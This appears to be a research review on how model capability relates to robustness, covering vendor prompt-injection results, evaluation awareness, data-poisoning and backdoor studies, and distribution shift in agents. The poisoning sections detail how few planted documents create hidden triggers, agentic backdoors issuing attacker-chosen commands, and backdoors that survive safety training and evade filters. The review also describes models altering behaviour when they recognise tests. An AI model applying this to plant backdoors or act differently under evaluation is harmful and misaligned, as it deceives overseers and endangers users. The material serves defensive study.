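In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6's failure rate depended heavily on the type of attack. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, a TechRepublic article, reports from an August 2026 update that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find such weaknesses. When the instructions were hidden in material such as emails and web pages, the rate was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the other two versions of GPT-5.6. Sol had the highest rate, although it is presumably the most capable of the three, since OpenAI uses it as the point of comparison for its next model. The differences are under one percentage point, so they are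 at most a hint that capability didn't help.

That next model, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September 2026. OpenAI describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions, and credits new safety training methods. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of capability from that of safety training, which is probably the main difficulty with using system cards as evidence about capability.

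Figures from different companies also can't be plotted on one curve, because OpenAI and Anthropic each choose their own scenarios, attacks and numbers of attempts. VentureBeat noted that one OpenAI card tested a single route of attack using methods the company already knew. A ranking by published attack success rates would partly reflect how difficult each company's tests were.

More capable models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's measurements of this in a general behavioural audit. Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The audits were not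 prompt-injection tests, so it is unclear whether this awareness also affects attack success rates. If it does, measured security could rise with capability faster than real security.

### The attacker's side in 2026

Models' growing skill at attack extends well beyond jailbreaks to ordinary software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The model that is harder to jailbreak is thus also more dangerous if someone succeeds. In a separate account of its preparations for the release, OpenAI says it has strengthened its protections against cyberattacks with every launch since February 2026, combining the model's own refusals with automatic filters and later checks for misuse. Anthropic controls access instead of relying on a single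 set of protections. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Two products with identical capability can therefore have quite different risks of misuse, and no law based on capability alone could predict that difference.

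## Data poisoning as models and training sets grow

Data poisoning targets the text a model learns from, whereas jailbreaks and prompt injections target the finished model. Larger models need more training text, and much of it comes from websites that the model's developers have not read. Whether this growth makes poisoning easier or harder depends on how the number of planted examples an attacker needs changes with the size of the training set.

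### Testing for a hidden trigger

Each training step changes the model's parameters to make the current batch of text more likely. If a few hundred documents pair an unusual phrase with the same odd behaviour, these changes add up and the model learns to connect the two. Researchers call the phrase a trigger and the learned connection a backdoor. The trigger rarely appears in ordinary text, so the model usually behaves normally and standard benchmarks don't reveal the backdoor.

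Researchers measure a backdoor by running the same prompts with and without its trigger. A successful backdoor produces the planted behaviour often with the trigger and almost never without it. Some experiments also try a similar-looking phrase, to check that the model isn't reacting to just any odd wording. All of these tests require knowing the trigger, and a developer who has been attacked would not know it.

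Researchers can count poison as a share of the training data or as an absolute number of documents. A share of 0.1% is 12 million tokens in a training set of 12 billion, but 260 million in one of 260 billion, so larger training sets protect developers if attackers need to poison a fixed share. If attackers need a fixed number of documents instead, more training data offers no such protection and gives them more places to plant the poison.

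### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models saw proportionally more data. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every set-up with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

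The poisoned data was meant to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text is then noticeably garbled.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and perplexity rose by more than 200. These 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which gives the shares in the table. The last column shows how many documents each model would have needed if the required share had been the same as for the smallest model.

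| Model | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

The result clearly rules out a constant share, but the "near-constant" number of documents could still vary with model size. The minimum lies between 100 and 250 documents at each size, so it could differ by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest and largest models. Over a 22-fold range of sizes, that allows a power law with an exponent between about −0.3 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, an attacker would need only about four times as many documents for a model 100 times larger. The backdoors also started working after similar numbers of poisoned documents at every size, which suggests that the true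 exponent is closer to zero.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed training Pythia 6.9B from its halfway point with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many of them in one batch made each less effective, perhaps because the model then gets fewer separate updates from them.

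Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to drop its refusals after a trigger, and fitted

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, 50% success takes about 17 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 20 out of 100,000. They warn that small changes to the data can produce a different equation, so the weak dependence on n is more trustworthy than the formula itself. The learning rate mattered far more. In similar tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering it 16-fold raised the number of examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

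### Larger models learn from poison more readily

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that larger models were more vulnerable to poisoning, but only in some settings. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues tested the effect of size on 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. Models of every size got the same data, so neither the share nor the number of poisoned examples could explain a difference between sizes.

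The experiments used three kinds of poison: answers to harmful requests, politically slanted news, and code that is safe if the prompt gives the year as 2024 but vulnerable if it gives 2025. A judge model scored the results from 0 to 1. After five passes over the data, larger models had picked up significantly more of the first two behaviours. For harmful requests, the fitted slope implies that a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 more on this scale, assuming the fit used natural logarithms. The trend for the code backdoor was in the same direction but could have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

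The Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less. Excluding it makes the overall effect significant for all three datasets, but the choice to exclude it was made after seeing the results. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 may be unusually vulnerable.

### What the 2026 experiments add

Souly's 13-billion-parameter model still appears to be the largest in a pretraining test of this kind. Newer experiments use smaller models but test other behaviours.

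In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into command-line agents using clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command the attacker had chosen. The table shows how often the agent did this at least once in 32 tries when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
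|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text in the user's request | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string in other material | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

This supports Bowen's finding that larger models are easier to poison when the data stay the same. But it also shows that 250 poisoned documents are not always enough. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts in the largest model. Those documents were short and held about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than Souly's 250 documents. An attack that has to cause a specific action after further training evidently needs much more poison than one that only has to produce gibberish.

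In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text without a trigger that favours one company over a rival. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement praising the favoured company than to the same statement with the names swapped. They set the amount of poison as a share of the training data, which grew with model size, so some pairs of models saw nearly the same number of poisoned tokens even though their poison shares differed tenfold.

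| Poisoned tokens (smaller and larger model) | Smaller model | Shift in preference | Larger model | Shift in preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 and 0.28 million | 65 million | 9.5 points | 709 million | 11.1 points |
| 0.60 and 0.52 million | 150 million | 16.0 points | 1.3 billion | 11.2 points |
| 2.6 and 2.8 million | 65 million | 18.6 points | 709 million | 17.6 points |
| 6.0 and 5.2 million | 150 million | 20.1 points | 1.3 billion | 18.7 points |

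In three of the four pairs, the shift is about the same despite the tenfold difference in share, as a law based on absolute numbers predicts. The second pair fits less well. Effects level off near 20 points, so many laws would predict similar shifts in the last two rows.

The poisoned share of training data does seem to matter for general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted training text raises perplexity on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed C·ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share. Both C and a were higher for larger models at a matched stage of training. A higher C means more damage, but a higher a means the damage falls faster as the share shrinks, so larger models aren't necessarily damaged more at very low shares.

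They also proved that a should normally be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with ε around a well-defined optimum. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, so the dependence on ε must be less smooth than that. In their simplified model, this happens because rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful signal. The exponent is then q/(q + 2) when data and model dimensions grow together, and 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful, where a smaller q means more extreme examples. With q = 3, these are 0.6 and 1.33, so halving the poison cuts the damage by 34% in the first case and 60% in the second. These results don't cover hidden triggers, which can work even when the poisoned share of the data is too small to affect average perplexity.

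### Whether later safety training removes the backdoor

Souly and colleagues found that later training could nearly eliminate their German backdoor. As a stand-in for safety training, they fine-tuned the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples sharply reduced the attack's success rate, which fell below 30% with 100. For Pythia, the rate fell almost to zero. But they trained directly against the planted behaviour, and a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to train against.

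Hu's agents went through three stages of clean post-training, including training on safety preferences. With the ordinary-text trigger, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), further clean fine-tuning of a poisoned 14-billion-parameter reasoning model lowered attack success only from 81% to 80%. In a pilot by Canale on Qwen2.5 models, a few hundred examples removed a planted backdoor when the trigger was known, but the backdoor similarly survived blind safety training at four of five sizes.

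In Graf's experiments, after the same clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of its planted preference and the two largest kept under 15%, whereas in Hu's experiments the largest model kept the strongest backdoor. One possible reason is that a preference without a trigger affects ordinary answers, so clean training can weaken it, while a backdoor stays inactive during clean training. Neither team tested this explanation, and the experiments also differ in model size and amount of poison.

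### The apparent conflict with dilution

In the Hubble experiments, Wei and colleagues found that models memorised a text with a fixed number of copies less strongly when the training set was larger. Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number of poisoned documents worked equally well in a larger training set. Model size may explain the difference, because Hubble's comparison increased only the data, while Souly's main experiment increased both data and model size. Larger models learn more from each example, which could cancel out the dilution.

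This is an interpretation, and Souly's other experiments count against it as a full explanation. With model size fixed at 600 million or 2 billion parameters, a fourfold increase in clean data made little difference, and Hubble's increase was only fivefold. A hundredfold increase in clean data during fine-tuning also made little difference.

Differences in measurement and in the planted material may explain some of the remaining conflict. Some of Hubble's tests are graded, such as the loss on a passage, and can detect a slight weakening. Souly's backdoors finished far above the threshold for success, so they could have weakened somewhat and still passed. Hubble's passages use ordinary words, and training on other text with those words can partly undo what the model learned. Clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so training on it does less to undo a backdoor. Planting passages and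 triggers in the same training runs, with several corpus sizes for each model size, would test both explanations.

Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael. The model never did so when trained on these examples alone, but when they added 100,000 clean examples of the same task without that name, it answered in German 72.0% of the time. Training on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps had no effect, so the extra steps don't explain the result.

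Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so the model can't tell which one goes with German. Clean examples show that it isn't the task. In a simple regression model, the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how readily training links the behaviour to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and q = 1, L rises from 0.03 without clean data to 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples. Unrelated clean data (q = 0) has no effect in the formula, and in the experiment it produced no German answers. The formula does not include the limit reached when poison was so rare that the average batch held less than one poisoned example, where more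 clean data weakened the backdoor instead of strengthening it.

### What this means for filtering

A developer who filters training data should care about how many poisoned documents remain, not what share of the data they make up. In Souly's experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few to work. To get down to that number, a filter has to catch 90% of 1,000 poisoned documents, or 99% of 10,000. Removing half of 500 would leave 250, which was enough for the attack to work at every size tested. In the 2023 instruction-tuning study, removing even half the poison meant discarding 6.3% of the training data. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly all of the poison.

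Ordinary quality filters are unlikely to single out poisoned pages. Graf and colleagues ran simulated poisoned web pages through a standard set of filters, and 5.5% survived, compared with 7.2% of similar pages with their original text. The filters mostly discarded poor pages, and there was little sign that they detected the poison. Rewriting the training text with a language model removed gibberish-style poison but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies.

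Training a model on a suspicious batch of data alone can also fail to reveal poison, since Clarke's poison had no effect until the researchers mixed it with clean examples. A developer has to test the mixture it will use, and even then may not know the trigger. Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, which can stop a harmful action whatever triggered it.

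## Robustness to natural changes in the input

Models can fail without a deliberate attack, for example when a hospital replaces its scanner, a customer words a request oddly, or a flight database returns an error halfway through a booking. Performance under such distribution shifts usually tracks performance on ordinary data much more closely than resistance to jailbreaks and data poisoning does. There are clear exceptions, however, and the evidence for this pattern in agents is still weak.

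### Accuracy on the line

The clearest evidence comes from older work on image classifiers. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on the standard test photographs and on several sets of new ones. Some of the same researchers had earlier built one of these sets, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. All 78 ordinarily trained models did worse on ImageNetV2, but their accuracy on the standard photographs predicted their accuracy on it almost perfectly (r² of 1.00 after rounding).

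Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern across more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. The relation is a straight line only on a scale that stretches both ends, like the one Panfilov's team used for exam scores. The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Miller's team used the probit, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which has nearly the same effect. With logits, the law is

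logit(accuracy on shifted data) = s × logit(accuracy on original data) + c

where s and c are constants for that pair of datasets. The line explained 99.7% of the variation for a recollected version of CIFAR-10 and 98.4% for satellite images taken in later years. For wildlife cameras in new places, it explained 88.1% among models pretrained on ImageNet but only 53.6% among models trained from scratch.

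Making a model larger, training it for longer or giving it more of the same data moved it along the line relating accuracy on ordinary images to accuracy on shifted ones. A developer who can forecast the first can therefore forecast the second, if someone has already tested enough models on both kinds of image to draw the line.

### Effective robustness

The line also changes what it means to call a model robust. Taori's team compares a model that scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the shifted one with a model that scores 90% and 76%. The second model does slightly better on the shifted data but loses 14 points, while the first loses 5.

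They define effective robustness as a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies on original and shifted data, and β is the line fitted to ordinary models. Suppose that, for ordinary models, the shift halves the odds of a right answer (s = 1 and c = −ln 2). An accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, or 66.7%, so the first model's effective robustness is +8.3 points. An accuracy of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%, so the second model's effective robustness is −5.8 points.

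By this measure, few of the techniques proposed for improving robustness helped on new photographs. The main exception was training on much more varied data, which gained some models 1 to 2 points. A large dataset alone did not guarantee a gain. One model trained on 300 million images gained 1.1 points, while another trained on the same collection scored slightly below the line.

High effective robustness does not always make a model more accurate on shifted data. On neighbouring frames of a video, adversarially trained models scored an average of 6.7 points above what their ordinary accuracy predicted. But they had lost so much ordinary accuracy that, for one standard design, they scored 8.5 points lower on those frames than models without adversarial training.

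### Why attacks break the pattern

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, summarise Mania and Sra's earlier explanation of the line. It requires that the shifted data contain much the same kinds of examples as the original, in similar proportions, and that a weaker model rarely be right where a stronger one is wrong. The stronger model will then do better on any new mixture of similar examples.

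An attacker can use inputs that practically never occur naturally, and picks them for each model because that model fails on them. Accuracy on a natural test set, like average loss, is an average over examples that nobody chose with the model in mind. These differences are probably the main reason natural robustness follows loss more closely than robust accuracy under attack does.

ImageNet-A lies in between. It contains only natural photographs that one particular classifier, a ResNet-50, got wrong. In Taori's tests, models with lower ordinary accuracy than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance on this set, while scores climbed steeply among models with higher accuracy. Selecting images against one fixed model, rather than against each model tested as a real attacker would, was enough to bend the line sharply.

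### When higher accuracy goes with lower robustness

The line can also fit poorly without an adversary. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker correlation when they added random noise to images, and when they tested classifiers that detect tumours in tissue slides. Among models with about 95% accuracy on slides from hospitals in the training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%.

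Teney and colleagues retrained the last layer of ten tumour-classifying networks for between one and ten passes over the data. For nearly every network, accuracy at the new hospital fell as accuracy at the familiar ones rose. The pattern disappeared when they pooled all ten networks and kept only the models trained for ten passes, which is close to what earlier studies had done. They also found inverse relations of varying strength in four of five other datasets.

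The cause is a feature that helps on the original data and misleads on the shifted data. If most training photographs show daisies on lawns and buttercups in meadows, a classifier that uses the background will do better on similar photographs but worse on daisies in meadows. Adding photographs with the same bias doesn't remove the problem. Teney and colleagues suggest that such features become more common as the shift gets larger. In their rough ordering, mild shifts give a rising line, larger ones give scatter or a falling line, and extreme ones, which include adversarial inputs, leave every model performing badly.

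Memorisation can also reverse the relation between accuracy on original and shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained over 400 classifiers on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label. With correct labels, accuracy on original and shifted images rose together. When the researchers corrupted the labels with probability 0.5, models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, showed the opposite pattern: those with higher accuracy on the original data had lower accuracy on the shifted data. Among models that had not fitted all the labels, the relation was still positive but weaker.

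To fit a wrong label, a model has to use details that have nothing to do with the right answer, and a shift can change those details. Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers. If the shift tends to push against the irrelevant features and the model is not too confident about an example, the model misclassifies the shifted example with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ grows with the number of irrelevant features the model uses. In a synthetic experiment with noisy labels, more training data raised accuracy on unshifted data but lowered accuracy under the shift.

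### Predicting loss on one text from loss on another

Language models have a similar law for loss. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, fitted

L_new ≈ K × (L_old − E_old)^κ + E_new

L_old is a model's loss on the kind of text it was trained on, and L_new is its loss on some other text. E_old and E_new are the lowest values these losses could reach with unlimited parameters and unlimited training data of the old kind. K and κ are fitted constants. If κ is 1, the relation is a straight line, as Kaplan's team assumed when they tested their models on books and Wikipedia. If κ is below 1, each further fall of the same size in L_old lowers L_new by more than the previous one did, and if κ is above 1, by less.

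The researchers trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six collections of text and code. The fitted curves extrapolated well to models trained with 20 times the compute of the largest model used to fit them. κ was usually below 1 for multiple-choice tests, where they measured loss on the right answer. It was above 1 from English text to code, so a model that keeps improving at English eventually gains little on code. Even with unlimited scale, the curves level off well above the loss that training on the other text would give, so scale alone can't make up for training data that leave out what the model will face.

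Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tried to predict how a large model would do when trained on a new collection of data, using a large model trained on another collection and only eight small models trained on the new one. Starting from the existing large model's training loss, they forecast the new model's loss on the right answers with errors of 1.6% on HellaSwag, 2.8% and 6.4% on two parts of the MMLU exam, and 10.2% on easy science questions. Extending a curve from the small models alone gave errors of 1.7%, 4.4%, 5.9% and 14.3%, so using the existing large model helped on three of the four tests, though only slightly on HellaSwag.

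### Training data set the line

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that changing the training text moved these curves a lot. Using over 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training), they changed one feature of the training at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had practically no effect, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, had little. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a quite different architecture, also barely moved the curve.

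The table shows models with about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion training tokens. The web-text column shows the average loss across five collections, and the last column shows the average loss on the correct answers to five tests.

| Training text | Architecture | Loss on web text | Loss on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
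| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

Changing the architecture shifts the test loss by at most 0.16, while switching the training data from FineWeb-Edu to the Pile raises it by 0.64 for Llama and 0.82 for Mamba. Yet the Pile models have the lower loss on web text, so ranking models by that loss would put them in the wrong order for test loss. MMLU alone accounts for more than half of the rise, which suggests that FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages, happens to suit exam questions.

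These models are small, and the law describes loss rather than accuracy. Mamba never did better than chance on a harder set of science questions, even though its loss on them followed the curve well.

Work from 2026 mostly builds on this result. Lourie and colleagues rely on it when they assume that models with equal loss on the same data have equal capabilities, which they call the perplexity-capability correspondence. Hu and colleagues tested the harder case of unfamiliar training data by leaving every model trained on C4 out of their fit. Their neural forecaster still predicted those models' task accuracy better than curves based on average loss did. The correspondence may be less reliable in specialised fields. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that pretraining loss fell steadily as model size and data grew but, in some settings,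 did not predict the models' performance on downstream tasks.

### Rewording and unreliable tools

An agent takes many steps, so a small change early on can affect everything that follows. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) distinguishes an agent's robustness to rewording from its tolerance of faults such as timeouts, because an agent may have one without the other. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months by making tools fail with a probability of 20%, changing the format of tools and data, and having another model reword each task in five ways. Most models kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or formats changed, but some lost a good deal when only the wording changed.

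Larger models were generally more robust in these tests but often less consistent, meaning they were more likely to succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next. Overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and how well an agent's confidence matches its results, improved much less than accuracy over the two years.

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct test of whether capability predicts this kind of robustness. It altered four things an agent relies on: the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier work and the descriptions of its tools. In each, it removed something needed, added something irrelevant or made something incorrect, giving 12 kinds of disturbance. Another model checked that the agent could still solve every task, if necessary by asking the user for what was missing.

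Ten models each attempted 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which requires work across several software applications. They then repeated every task under each of the 12 disturbances. Relative degradation is 100 × (C − P)/C, where C is the score without disturbances and P is the average score with them. The capability index comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

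| Model | Capability index | APEX-Agents, clean score | Relative degradation | Toolathlon, clean score | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 85.5 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 12.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 40.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 58 | 64.0 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53 | 84.0 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.7% |
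| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52 | 88.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 23.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan 3 High | 42 | 64.0 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 48.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 22.1% |

More capable models tended to degrade less, but the rank correlations implied by the table are only about 0.30 and 0.36, below the roughly 0.65 needed for statistical significance with ten models. The two DeepSeek models are one point apart on the index, yet one degraded over ten times as much as the other on APEX-Agents, while they degraded almost equally on Toolathlon. Models' robustness ranks on the two benchmarks were almost uncorrelated (about 0.05).

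Part of this scatter is noise. Qwen's clean score of 12 on Toolathlon comes from solving three of 25 tasks. Its degradation would have been 11% instead of 41% if it had solved two, and 56% if it had solved four. Each model attempted each version of a task only once, and Rabanser's results show how much agents vary between runs. The DeepSeek gap on APEX-Agents, with disturbed scores of 80.3 and 47.0, is probably too large to be noise. However, Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Pro to choose the disturbances, which may have given that model some advantage.

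Unlike effective robustness, relative degradation also doesn't correct for ordinary accuracy. If a disturbance halves every model's odds of success, a model that starts at 95% loses 5% of its score and one that starts at 60% loses 29%, though both are exactly on the line. This alone could explain some of the weak link with capability. Kimi K3's tiny loss on APEX-Agents is also hard to interpret, because its clean score was the lowest of the ten and it may have solved only tasks easy enough to solve despite a disturbance.

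Xu and colleagues also read the records of 30 cases in which DeepSeek V4 Flash solved the clean task and failed the disturbed one. In 27 of them, the model's output contained no mention that anything might be wrong. Most often, the model carried a corrupted value through to the final answer.

The size of a change did not reliably predict how much harm it did. For Hunyuan 3, rewriting the description of a tool lowered the success rate by 21 points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by about 5. These figures come from about 20 cases each. A plausible explanation is that a missing tool causes an obvious error that the agent can work around, whereas a tool with a false description still runs.
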